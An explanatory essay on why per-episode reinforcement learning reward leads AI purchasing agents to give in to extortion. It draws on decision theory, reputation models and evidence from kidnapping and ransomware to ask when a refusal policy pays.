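# Why per-episode reward teaches AI agents to give in to threats, and how training could teach refusal

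## Threats, policies and training episodes

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent acts and receives a score for how well things went, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers often score each run of a task separately. Once a threat has arrived, giving in usually does less damage than the threatened harm, so an agent scored this way tends to learn to give in. A reputation for refusing might bring the agent fewer threats, but the score for a single run doesn't include that benefit. Economists and philosophers have argued about blackmail for decades, and their arguments now have a practical use because companies let AI agents handle purchasing and bargaining.

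Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a small manufacturer. A stranger demands $1,000 within the hour and threatens to shut down the company's ordering system for a day by flooding it with junk traffic. The outage would cost the company $10,000. The attack would cost the stranger $500 and earn nothing. The sums match those in the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, in which Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 and demands $1,000 not to.

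The stranger's message is a threat, also called extortion. In a threat, the speaker says they will harm the target unless the target meets a demand, even though carrying out the harm would leave the speaker worse off. Here the stranger is the extortionist and the purchasing agent is the target. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) built 101 scenarios involving threats to test language models. In their opening example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business owner leaves the local market.

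### Telling extortion from warnings and from trade

The speaker's own loss matters in that definition because it separates threats from warnings. The economist Schelling (1980) held that a person who threatens announces something he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the moment came. He preferred the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, but she is making a threat if she says she will shoot.

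*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) puts more weight on intention. A dancer who tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her if he says it will be an accident, and threatening her if he says he will do it on purpose. The article also considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that a person can make a threat while secretly hoping that the target resists. For example, a government that has long wanted a piece of land might demand a withdrawal and be delighted when the other side refuses. The article replies that a threat works as long as the speaker convincingly appears reluctant.

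Schelling's distinction is more useful to a target choosing how to respond. Refusing to give in removes the reason to make a threat if attacking would only hurt the attacker, but it gives an attacker who wants to attack anyway no reason to stop.

Trade is harder to separate from extortion, because a shopkeeper who wants $5 for a hamburger is also telling the customer to pay or go without. One approach compares each outcome with a default, meaning what would have happened if nobody had made an offer or a threat. Under the definitions in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while an extortionist threatens to leave the target worse off than it. But people disagree about what the default is. In an example from *Extortion and trade negotiations*, managers want to cut wages, and the union takes the company's tradition of decent pay as the default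 while the managers take a profitable company as theirs. Similarly, a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them looks like a blackmailer, but less so if they merely wandered into a shot of somebody else.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on expectations instead. You are dealing with extortionists if you are worse off when other people expect you to pay, and with trading partners if you are better off. Suppliers who expect the purchasing agent to pay for parts will offer it parts, which is good for the manufacturer. But strangers who expect it to pay to avoid attacks will threaten to attack, which leaves the manufacturer worse off.

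The test leaves some hard cases. Suppose a neighbour plays loud music and asks for $10 to turn it down. If he likes it loud, his offer is a trade, since it gives you an option you would otherwise lack. If he turned it up to collect the $10, it is extortion. You may have no way to tell which it is, because the noise and the offer are the same in both cases. A café that gives customers who never tip a slightly worse latte could be doing either, depending on how the staff would make the coffee if nobody tipped. And someone facing an attacker who is going to strike regardless may be glad of the chance to pay for a lighter blow.

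Hard bargaining poses a different problem. If a supplier insists on nine-tenths of the gains from a deal, a buyer known for accepting such terms does better than one who never trades, but worse than one known for holding out for half. Whether accepting is a good policy therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with. An agent that refused everything resembling pressure would refuse extortion but also lose ordinary business.

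### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Once the stranger's message has arrived, the purchasing agent can pay or refuse. Paying costs $1,000. Refusing costs $10,000 if the attack follows, so paying is cheaper on average whenever the chance of an attack exceeds one in ten. The agent might doubt that the stranger will follow through, since attacking after a refusal would cost the stranger $500 and gain nothing. Extortionists therefore look for ways to commit themselves to carrying out their threats. Schelling lists several, including handing the decision to someone who would enjoy carrying out the punishment.

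A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and it can be chosen before any message arrives. It covers situations that may never come up, and it can mix actions, as in "pay three times in ten." A refusal policy means not paying when a threat comes, whatever the harm in the single case. Other people can learn a policy and respond to it, even before the agent has acted. A stranger who expects a refusal stands to lose $500 and gain nothing. The policy can therefore save the manufacturer money by deterring threats, although refusing costs more than paying on mornings when a threat does come.

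In Schelling's analysis, a party that visibly commits itself gains the equivalent of the first move, and the other side has to adapt. A target can gain this advantage by committing to refuse, but an extortionist can also gain it by committing to attack everyone who refuses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case of two programs that can read each other's code and finds no obvious solution even there. The target might refuse and the extortionist, foreseeing that, might stay away. It seems equally plausible that the extortionist commits first and the target, foreseeing that, gives in.

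### What decision theories advise about blackmail

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should evaluate acts or something closer to policies. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that it chooses that act. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third view, known as FDT. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure that other people may be modelling. It chooses the output that would lead to the best results, taking into account that their predictions would change to match it.

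Yudkowsky and Soares compare the three on a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it, and then only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop the program. She predicts the target's decision perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. The target receives her letter and must decide whether to pay.

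A follower of CDT pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A follower of EDT also pays, because once the letter has come, paying is evidence of a much smaller loss than refusing. A follower of FDT refuses, even after receiving the letter, because it compares the whole history that would result from each output of its decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "pay", the blackmailer sends the letter and the agent loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she never sends the letter.

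Under FDT, paying is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses $1,000,000 in those cases, an average of $900, which is less than the $1,000 a payer loses every time. At an error rate of 0.11%, the average loss is $1,100, and FDT favours paying. (The paper gives 0.011%, apparently a slip, since that rate gives an average loss of only $110.) The choice depends on how often threats still reach a refuser and how much each one costs.

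XOR Blackmail is a second case in which CDT and EDT disagree. A homeowner hears a rumour of a termite infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Followers of EDT pay, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying does not affect whether there are termites. This is not extortion as defined here, since nobody threatens to cause harm, but it shows that followers of CDT pay a blackmailer only when the payment prevents something.

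In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that FDT's verdict on blackmail is badly wrong. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people very reliably but not infallibly, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again, so refusing has no value as a signal. Schwarz writes that of course the victim should pay. FDT recommends refusing because a person who refuses would probably not have received the demand. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because the demand has already been made.

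Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection by noting that followers of CDT would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refusal in advance. If making that commitment is rational, they argue, then so is behaving predictably as though one had made it, which saves the expense of arranging it. Some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent can want to bind itself today against what it would rationally do tomorrow.

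The dispute is partly about how to measure success. Schwarz compares results decision by decision, and among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare results across all the situations an agent is likely to meet, including the many in which a refuser gets no letter. Schwarz grants that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but does not accept that this makes refusal rational. Both sides also acknowledge a gap in FDT. It requires the agent to imagine a fixed mathematical function giving an output that it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that.

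Someone training an agent can leave much of this disagreement unsettled. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says that nearly everyone agrees an agent should make itself into a refuser beforehand if it can. The dispute is over what to do once the threat has been made. Schwarz likewise treats an engineer's choice of decision rule as a separate and sensible question. The engineer wants the agent to do well over its lifetime, and a trainer is in the same position. Schwarz even suggests a design, a CDT agent proud or vengeful enough that it would rather see both sides suffer than submit.

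### Two reasons to refuse

Two different considerations can favour refusal, and they call for different remedies in training.

One way a refusal can prevent threats is through ordinary cause and effect, because people who see or hear about it are less inclined to threaten the same target later. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that meeting a $10,000 demand may cost well over $10,000, because the payment invites more demands. A causal decision theorist who looks far enough ahead would accept this, since future threats are among the effects of today's act. If the purchasing agent expects a hundred similar messages over the coming year and believes that one public refusal would prevent most of them, CDT may well favour refusing the first.

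The other consideration is that the extortionist may have predicted the target's policy before sending the threat, perhaps by testing a copy of the same model or reading its published instructions. Refusing now cannot change that prediction. Followers of FDT still take the connection between the refusal and the prediction into account, while followers of CDT who are deciding after the threat do not. Schwarz isolates this consideration in the $1 case by stipulating that no future blackmailer will learn anything from the refusal.

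The phrase "CDT-style compliance" should therefore refer only to paying that results from choosing after the threat has arrived and counting only consequences within a short horizon. Causal decision theory (CDT) itself does not require a short horizon. Training normally settles an agent's policy before an extortionist examines it, so the extortionist's prediction is one of the effects of training, and a trainer who accepts CDT can count it.

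### Reinforcement learning and the episode

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which the environment presents a state, the agent selects an action according to its policy, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. For the purchasing agent, the environment is the inbox, the marketplace and everyone who writes to the agent. An action might be placing an order or sending a payment. The reward is a number, which could be the value of the parts the agent obtains minus the money the company spends or loses.

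An episode is one self-contained run of a task. A robot's episode might end when it reaches its goal or falls over, and the purchasing agent's might end when the day's orders are complete. At that point the training process adds up the rewards. With $r_1$ for the reward after the first action and $r_T$ for the reward after the last, the total is

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the aim is to find the policy that maximizes the expected value of this sum. In a language-model agent, the network's weights encode the policy. These are the millions or billions of numbers that determine how likely each word or action is in a given situation.

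One common training method runs many episodes, compares each episode's total reward with the average, and updates the policy's weights so that actions from above-average episodes become more likely and actions from below-average episodes less likely. The agent's probability of paying rises or falls according to the total reward that followed paying and refusing, even if the agent has no view about decision theory and doesn't reason about its reputation. Per-episode reward counts only what happens within the episode being scored.

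Suppose each episode is one day of purchasing. On a day with a threat, paying subtracts $1,000 from that day's total, and refusing subtracts $10,000 if an attack follows. Any threats that the refusal prevents would have come on other days, so preventing them changes only those days' totals.

A further problem arises when an extortionist can predict the agent's behavior. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the standard assumption in reinforcement learning is that the environment is fixed independently of the agent's policy. This is roughly true of weather, but not of an extortionist who has studied the purchasing agent, because the agent's policy affects how often it receives threats.

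## Working out whether a refusal policy pays

A small model with invented numbers shows how many threats a refusal policy has to prevent before it pays.

Suppose that every threat demands 10 points from the target, that the harm would cost it 15, and that extortionists always carry out a threat after a refusal. The payment probability, written $q$, is the chance that the target pays when threatened. The threat rate is the share of episodes in which the target receives a threat. Adaptive extortionists threaten less often when targets of this kind pay less often, so the threat rate rises with $q$:

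$$t(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.$$

The following population, for example, would produce this formula. In one episode out of ten, the target meets someone who will threaten it however it is likely to respond. In another one, it meets nobody who would ever make a threat. In the other eight, it meets an extortionist who weighs the chance of payment against the cost of an attack. Because their costs differ, some extortionists need only a slim chance of payment and others need near certainty. If the chances they need are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share $q$ of them will threaten.

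The target's average loss per episode is the threat rate multiplied by the average loss once a threat has arrived:

$$L(q) = t(q)\,[10q + 15(1-q)].$$

A target that always gives in receives threats in 90% of episodes and loses an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 points per episode. A target that always refuses receives them in 10% of episodes and loses an average of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. Refusing loses more than giving in each time a threat arrives, but the target that always refuses loses only a sixth as much overall.

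The result depends on the extortionists adapting to the target's policy. If the target receives threats in half of all episodes regardless of its policy, always paying loses an average of 5 points per episode and always refusing loses 7.5, so it should pay.

| | Always pay | Pay half the time | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss once threatened | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Threat rate, adaptive extortionists | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
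| Loss per episode, adaptive extortionists | 9 | 6.25 | 1.5 |
| Loss per episode, threat rate fixed at 0.5 | 5 | 6.25 | 7.5 |

### The condition for refusal

Write $D$ for the demand and $H$ for the expected harm after a refusal. Always refusing beats always paying when $t(0) \times H$ is less than $t(1) \times D$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{t(0)}{t(1)} < \frac{D}{H}.$$

The left side is the threat rate under refusal divided by the threat rate under payment. The right side is 10/15, or two-thirds, so refusal is the better policy if it prevents more than a third of the threats. It prevents eight-ninths of them when extortionists adapt, and none when the threat rate is fixed.

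Refusal is harder to justify for the purchasing agent in the earlier example. The stranger demands only a tenth of the threatened damage, so refusal has to prevent more than nine threats in ten. The smaller the demand is compared with the harm, the harder it is to justify refusing. Governments face a similar choice over terrorism. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game to study when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. They also considered spending meant to make terrorists less likely to succeed. In the condition above, such spending would lower $H$ and make refusal easier to justify.

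Bluffing also lowers $H$. If extortionists carry out only 80% of their threats after a refusal, the expected harm is 12 points, and refusal is the better policy if it prevents more than a sixth of the threats. If they carry out fewer than two-thirds, refusing loses less than 10 points per threat on average, so the target should refuse even if doing so deters nobody. For example, with a fixed threat rate of 0.5 and half the threats being bluffs, refusing loses 3.75 points per episode and paying loses 5.

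The estimate of how often people bluff should come from threats against targets with a record of refusing. Bluffers have little to gain from threatening such targets, so the people who still threaten them may be unusually willing to follow through.

### One calculating extortionist

Now suppose that the target faces a single extortionist who will carry out his threat if the target refuses, at a cost to himself of 5 points. He gains 10 with probability $q$ and loses 5 with probability $1-q$, so his expected profit from making the threat is

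$$10q - 5(1-q) = 15q - 5.$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above one-third. The stranger who threatens the purchasing agent has the same break-even point, since an attack would cost him half as much as he demands.

A target that pays three times in ten is therefore safe from this extortionist, and it doesn't need to refuse every time. But cutting $q$ from 1 to 0.5 would raise the target's loss per encounter from 10 points to 12.5, because the extortionist would still threaten it every time and half of the threats would end in harm. Refusing more often brings no benefit here until $q$ falls to one-third. In the mixed population, each reduction in $q$ makes some extortionists drop out and lowers the target's loss.

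Bluffing makes this extortionist harder to deter. If he carries out only half of his refused threats, he loses an average of 2.5 points per refusal, and his break-even point falls to one-fifth.

Retaliation, by contrast, makes threats less profitable. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob can respond to Alice's attack by destroying $2,000 of her money, which costs him $1,000. If he is certain to retaliate, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. With a demand of $1,000, threatening Bob is then profitable only if he pays more than about 71% of the time, up from a third. But an attack now costs Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000.

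### The chain-store paradox

So far we have assumed that the extortionists know $q$. In practice they may have to infer it from the target's past behavior. Economists have studied this kind of inference using a puzzle that Reinhard Selten published in 1978, in which a chain store has branches in a series of towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The rival wants to open if the chain will share, but not if it will fight.

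The calculating extortionist and his target are playing the same game. Opening a shop is like making a threat, sharing the market is like paying, and starting a price war is like refusing and suffering the harm.

Selten reasons backward from the last encounter. Suppose that twenty extortionists can threaten the target, one after another, and that everybody knows this. When the twentieth makes his threat, the target has no later extortionists to deter. It would lose 5 points more by refusing than by paying, so it pays. The nineteenth extortionist can work this out. Since refusing him would not change what happens in the last encounter, the target pays him too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth and so on back to the first, so every extortionist makes a threat and the target pays them all.

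Selten thought it more plausible that the chain would fight early rivals to discourage later ones. Trockel (1986) describes the paradox as formal analysis failing to confirm that this deterrence would work. In that analysis, as Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, a rival who had watched the chain fight everybody so far would still expect it to share the market next time.

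### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Selten's conclusion depends on everyone knowing for certain what the chain wants. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) instead let the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. The equivalent for threats is a stubborn target that would rather suffer the harm than give in, such as Schwarz's proud or vengeful agent.

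An ordinary target can now gain by behaving like a stubborn one. Stubborn targets never pay, so a single payment proves that the target is ordinary. Selten's argument then applies, and every later extortionist threatens the target. By refusing, the target loses 5 points more than it would by paying, but later extortionists remain unsure whether it is stubborn, and each threat that this prevents saves it 10 points.

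The doubt needed to deter an extortionist depends on how many encounters remain. In the last one, an ordinary target pays, so an extortionist with a break-even point of one-third stays away only if he thinks the target is more than two-thirds likely to be stubborn. With two encounters left, an ordinary target will sometimes refuse to discourage the last extortionist, so a probability above four-ninths is enough. Each additional encounter multiplies the required probability by two-thirds. With 18 or more encounters left, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the target is stubborn will keep extortionists away. In Kreps and Wilson's own example, the rival stands to lose as much as it could gain, and the same chance is enough whenever more than ten encounters remain.

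Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result by assuming a different doubt among rivals. In their model, the chain always does better in a single town by sharing, but rivals think it might be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. This is arguably closer to an AI agent's situation, since its developer may have trained it to refuse. They found that a reputation is worth more when more encounters lie ahead and when the chain gives those future encounters more weight. They also showed that if the encounters never end, fighting can deter rivals even when they have no such doubt, because there is no last encounter for Selten's argument to start from. But an endless series also has many other equilibria, so deterrence isn't guaranteed.

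### A limit on the cost of building a reputation

Levine and Fudenberg (1989) prove a more general theorem in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and can see everything that happened before. The opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the player always following the strategy it would most like to commit to. The theorem puts a lower bound on the player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which nobody could gain by changing only their own). This bound approaches the payoff from full commitment as the player becomes more patient.

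The proof relies on a limit to how often the player can surprise its opponents, which *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains in detail. In the extortion model, an extortionist makes a threat only if he thinks the chance of a refusal is below two-thirds. When the target does refuse, everyone watching should raise their estimate of the chance that it is stubborn by a factor of at least 1.5. An estimate that starts at one in a thousand can rise by that factor at most 17 times, because an 18th increase would take it above 1.

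A target that always refuses will therefore suffer at most 17 attacks and lose at most 255 points, however many extortionists it faces. A target that always pays loses 10 points to each extortionist, so by the 26th it has lost more than the refuser ever will.

This calculation assumes that the target will survive long enough to benefit. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games in which an early defeat can remove a player, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank. Play may then end before the player has established a reputation. A company that could survive only five attacks can't count on a benefit that might take 17 attacks to secure.

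Patience matters because the harm from refusing comes before the benefit. Kreps and Wilson analyze the case where the player discounts the future. With the numbers used here, an ordinary target gives in to the first threat if it values each encounter less than one-third as much as the one before. Per-episode reward gives later episodes zero weight, which is well below that threshold.

Extortionists also have to learn what the target did. A refusal that nobody else hears about deters only the person who received it, and a target that gives in secretly may keep its reputation for refusing. Unreliable information makes a reputation slower to build. Mailath and Samuelson compare a firm whose customers see exactly how hard it worked with one whose customers see a signal that is right two times in three. With the unreliable signal, an observation that contradicts the customers' expectations can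 provide less than a tenth as much evidence, so the firm may need many more periods to convince them.

Levine and Fudenberg caution that in games where one side moves first, some strategies may look identical from outside. Nobody can tell a target that would refuse from one that would give in until somebody threatens it. The same problem can ruin a shop with a good product that no customer will try. It does less damage to a potential target of extortion, because a target loses nothing while nobody threatens it.

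### Extortionists who commit first

All of these results favour the player with a reputation to protect, and that player could be the extortionist. A criminal group that threatens thousands of companies once each has many encounters ahead of it, while each company has only one. Carrying out a costly attack on one company may persuade the next thousand to pay. The group therefore has the same reason to carry out its threats as a target with many future encounters has to refuse them.

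When both sides expect to meet repeatedly, the theorems become weaker. Mailath and Samuelson note that the two players usually can't both get the payoff they would each get by committing first. Kreps and Wilson analyse a case in which one chain faces the same rival again and again, and each suspects that the other might enjoy fighting. They end up in a game of chicken, in which each side keeps fighting, hoping the other will give up first.

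In their continuous-time solution, with the numbers used here, the side that seems more likely to be stubborn has the advantage. Suppose the extortionist thinks there is a 20% chance that the target is stubborn, and the target thinks there is a 10% chance that the extortionist is. An ordinary target can then expect half the benefit of complete deterrence. If the two probabilities are equal, fighting uses up all the potential gains, so on average an ordinary target does no better than if it had paid every time, and an ordinary extortionist does no better than if he had never made a threat.

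If an extortionist has already committed himself irrevocably to threatening the target and attacking it if it refuses, refusing deters nothing and leaves the target 5 points worse off than paying. *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the possibility of a target that ignores any evidence that a threat is credible. Extortionists who foresaw this would have no reason to commit themselves, since they would lose 5 points with each attack and gain nothing. But the target would still suffer the full harm from anyone who had already committed himself or who wrongly expected it to pay.

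The same essay reports an argument that the side worse at predicting the other may have the advantage, because its opponent can see its commitments and has to adapt to them. An AI agent whose behaviour outsiders can easily test might gain in this way from a firm policy of refusal, but not against an extortionist who had stopped watching what it does.

For a trainer, extortionists who have already committed themselves belong in the fixed part of the threat rate, which is the share of episodes in which the target is threatened whatever its policy. This share is 10% in the model. If a target that always pays is threatened in 90% of episodes, refusal remains the better policy as long as the fixed share is below 60%.

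## Whether real extortionists respond to refusal

The case for refusal depends on threats becoming rarer when targets stop paying. Most of the evidence on this comes from kidnapping and ransomware. Paying probably encourages extortion in general, but it is less clear that a target protects itself by refusing, because extortionists often can't tell who will refuse, or don't check.

### Kidnapping for ransom

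The United States adopted its policy of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers in 1973, according to the RAND Corporation review *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018). The group Black September had seized two American diplomats in Sudan and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail, and the terrorists killed both men hours later. Officials now defend the policy mainly as a deterrent.

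Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether concessions lead to more kidnappings. They compared the United States and Britain with ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. They also looked at the European Union without Britain, which overlaps with the ten. Their statistical model relates how often kidnappers take each group's citizens to the kidnappers' earlier success in winning concessions, and allows the kidnapping rate to shift at unknown dates. These successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

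If the 2001–2013 figures captured the whole difference between conceding and refusing, refusal would prevent 39% to 47% of kidnappings. That would be above the one-third threshold in the earlier model but far below the nine-tenths that the purchasing agent needs.

A complete switch from paying to refusing might have a larger effect, because the groups' concession rates were fairly close. Kidnappers won concessions in about 11% of American cases and 10% of British ones in those years, compared with 24% for the ten paying countries. The threat-rate curve is therefore untested outside payment probabilities of about 0.1 to 0.24.

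Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s, finds little evidence that the American policy deters kidnappers. One terrorism database records 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, against 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, head the list. But these counts don't show that refusal failed, because they aren't adjusted for how many of each country's citizens were in dangerous places. There were also only about eight American cases a year on average, so chance alone would typically move the annual total by about three, which could hide a moderate deterrent effect.

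New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* likewise found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. It attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

### Why the kidnapping studies disagree

New America compares countries with one another, while Brandt and colleagues estimate how kidnapping responds to the kidnappers' past success. Both findings could be right. Suppose kidnappers seize any foreigner they can find and learn the person's nationality afterwards. A French ransom then encourages more kidnapping, and some of the new victims are American. The payment raises the threat rate for everyone, so a comparison between countries shows no difference. According to Jenkins, kidnappers in conflict zones often take whoever is available, and criminal gangs sometimes sell their captives to terrorist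 groups.

Kidnappers who hold people of several nationalities may also benefit from holding those whose governments won't pay, because killing one of them can frighten the other governments into paying quickly. Refusal then gives kidnappers less reason to release an American, but doesn't necessarily deter them from capturing one.

Secret deals make the comparison even harder. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing Americans held in Lebanon, despite its public policy against concessions. The kidnappers released some hostages and took more. Terrorists who learn of such deals have reason to doubt the official policy. Researchers may also count a country that made concessions as one that refused if they don't know about the deal.

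Researchers could also wrongly attribute an increase in European hostages to ransoms when it has more to do with where the kidnappers operate. Jenkins mentions anecdotal evidence that al-Qaeda's kidnappers took many Europeans after 2001 because they were operating in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to catch.

The clearest sign in Jenkins's review that kidnappers adapt comes from Argentina in the 1970s. The government refused to bargain with urban guerrillas, but companies paid to recover their executives. The guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. They could easily tell a government from a company, so refusal seems to have protected officials by moving the threat to executives.

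Jenkins concludes that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their organisations does more to reduce kidnapping than any policy on concessions. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, but few criminals try to kidnap for ransom there because they are likely to go to prison.

Refusal may also lead to more hostage deaths. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages. If the no-concessions policy explained the whole gap, refusal would have to prevent about three-quarters of kidnappings to reduce American hostage deaths, well above the 39% to 47% calculated earlier. But the policy probably explains only part of the gap, since these groups are especially hostile to the United States. The calculation also leaves out the people terrorists would kill with weapons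 bought with ransom money.

### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs encrypt or steal an organisation's data, then demand money to restore it or keep it private. Most victims now refuse to pay. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that about 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low. Total payments fell by 8%, to roughly $820 million, but claimed attacks rose by about half.

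Figures for the third quarter of 2026 are similar. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the incidents the company handled ended without a payment. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, describes a steeper drop at the security company GuidePoint, where the share of clients paying fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, though the later figure represents only about six of 29 clients.

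Attacks nevertheless appear to be at a record high. GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims in the quarter. The research company Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), and the security company Check Point found 2,830 victims listed on the gangs' websites (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

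These figures probably exaggerate the increase in attacks, which weakens the evidence that refusal doesn't deter ransomware gangs. Gangs list victims on their websites mainly to pressure those who haven't paid. If they listed every victim who refused and nobody who paid, a fall in the payment rate from 50% to 21% would raise the number of listings by 58% even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Some listings are also old. A gang called DeadLock published most of its victims in one batch in July, apparently from earlier cases. Most of these figures come from companies that sell security services, each of which sees only some of the attacks.

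A real increase could also have other causes. Pogorelec reports that 117 gangs claimed victims in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second. Many gangs now steal data without encrypting it, which takes less work. Attacks might have increased faster if more victims had paid.

Victims who still pay also keep the business going. In GuidePoint's cases, the average payment was $321,000 in the latest quarter, up from $240,000 a year earlier. Because a smaller share of clients paid, the average income per case fell from about $120,000 to $66,000, but a gang with low costs could still make a good profit.

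### What an attack costs the extortionist

The gang CL0P shows how low those costs can be. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes a 2021 campaign in which CL0P used a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer product to steal data from more than 100 organisations. A method of exploiting the flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that nearly 25% of the victims paid, probably earning the gang tens of millions of dollars. CL0P has since used the same approach in four more campaigns.

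A small addition to the earlier model shows why such a gang is hard to deter. Write $k$ for the cost of preparing a threat, which the extortionist bears whether or not the target pays, and $c$ for the cost of carrying it out. With a demand of $D$, his expected profit is

$$qD - (1-q)c - k,$$

which is positive when

$$q > \frac{c+k}{D+c}.$$

For the stranger who threatened the purchasing agent and had no preparation costs, this gives the same break-even point as before, one-third. Publishing stolen data costs almost nothing, so CL0P's break-even point is roughly $k/D$. Suppose CL0P spent $300,000 on the flaw, used it against 100 victims, and received $400,000 from each victim who paid. Then $k$ is $3,000 per victim, and the campaign covers that cost if more than 0.75% of victims pay. Including the gang's labour would raise this figure, but the payment rate could still fall far below 25% before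 the gang had reason to stop.

The risk of arrest also belongs in $k$, because an extortionist faces it even if the target pays. This helps explain why a country can have little kidnapping even though families there usually pay.

### Laws against paying

On 3 December 2026, the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware gangs. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) argues that criminals will have less reason to attack organisations that can't pay. The ban is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

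Criminals can recognise a school or a hospital, but they may not know which companies the ban covers, because the government, citing security, won't publish a list of infrastructure operators. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Experts have also questioned whether the ban would change which victims gangs choose, since gangs mostly attack whoever is vulnerable.

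Italy and Colombia outlawed kidnapping ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect, and Jenkins warns that such laws may lead people to negotiate in secret. North Carolina and Florida barred public bodies from paying ransomware demands in 2021 and 2022. Comparing their public bodies with those in similar states without such bans, before and after the bans took effect, would test deterrence better than worldwide totals, which also reflect changes in the gangs' costs and methods.

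### A checklist for an AI agent

The human evidence suggests six questions for anyone estimating how an AI agent's payment probability would affect the threats it receives.

1. **Can extortionists tell that this agent refuses?** Outsiders can test a deployed model more easily than a government's resolve, but only if they know which model they are dealing with. A purchasing agent that writes under an employee's name may get no protection from its record.

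2. **Do they choose their targets before making threats?** CL0P stole from everyone it could reach. By contrast, Coveware describes gangs that study the online profiles of senior lawyers before approaching them. Automation could push extortionists either way, since software makes it cheap to threaten thousands of agents and also cheap to research each one first.

3. **What do threats cost to prepare and carry out?** AI tools may reduce preparation costs by finding weaknesses and writing messages, while the attack itself costs as much as before. An agent that keeps good records and reports threats to the police could make arrest more likely, though this would do little against criminals in countries that protect them.

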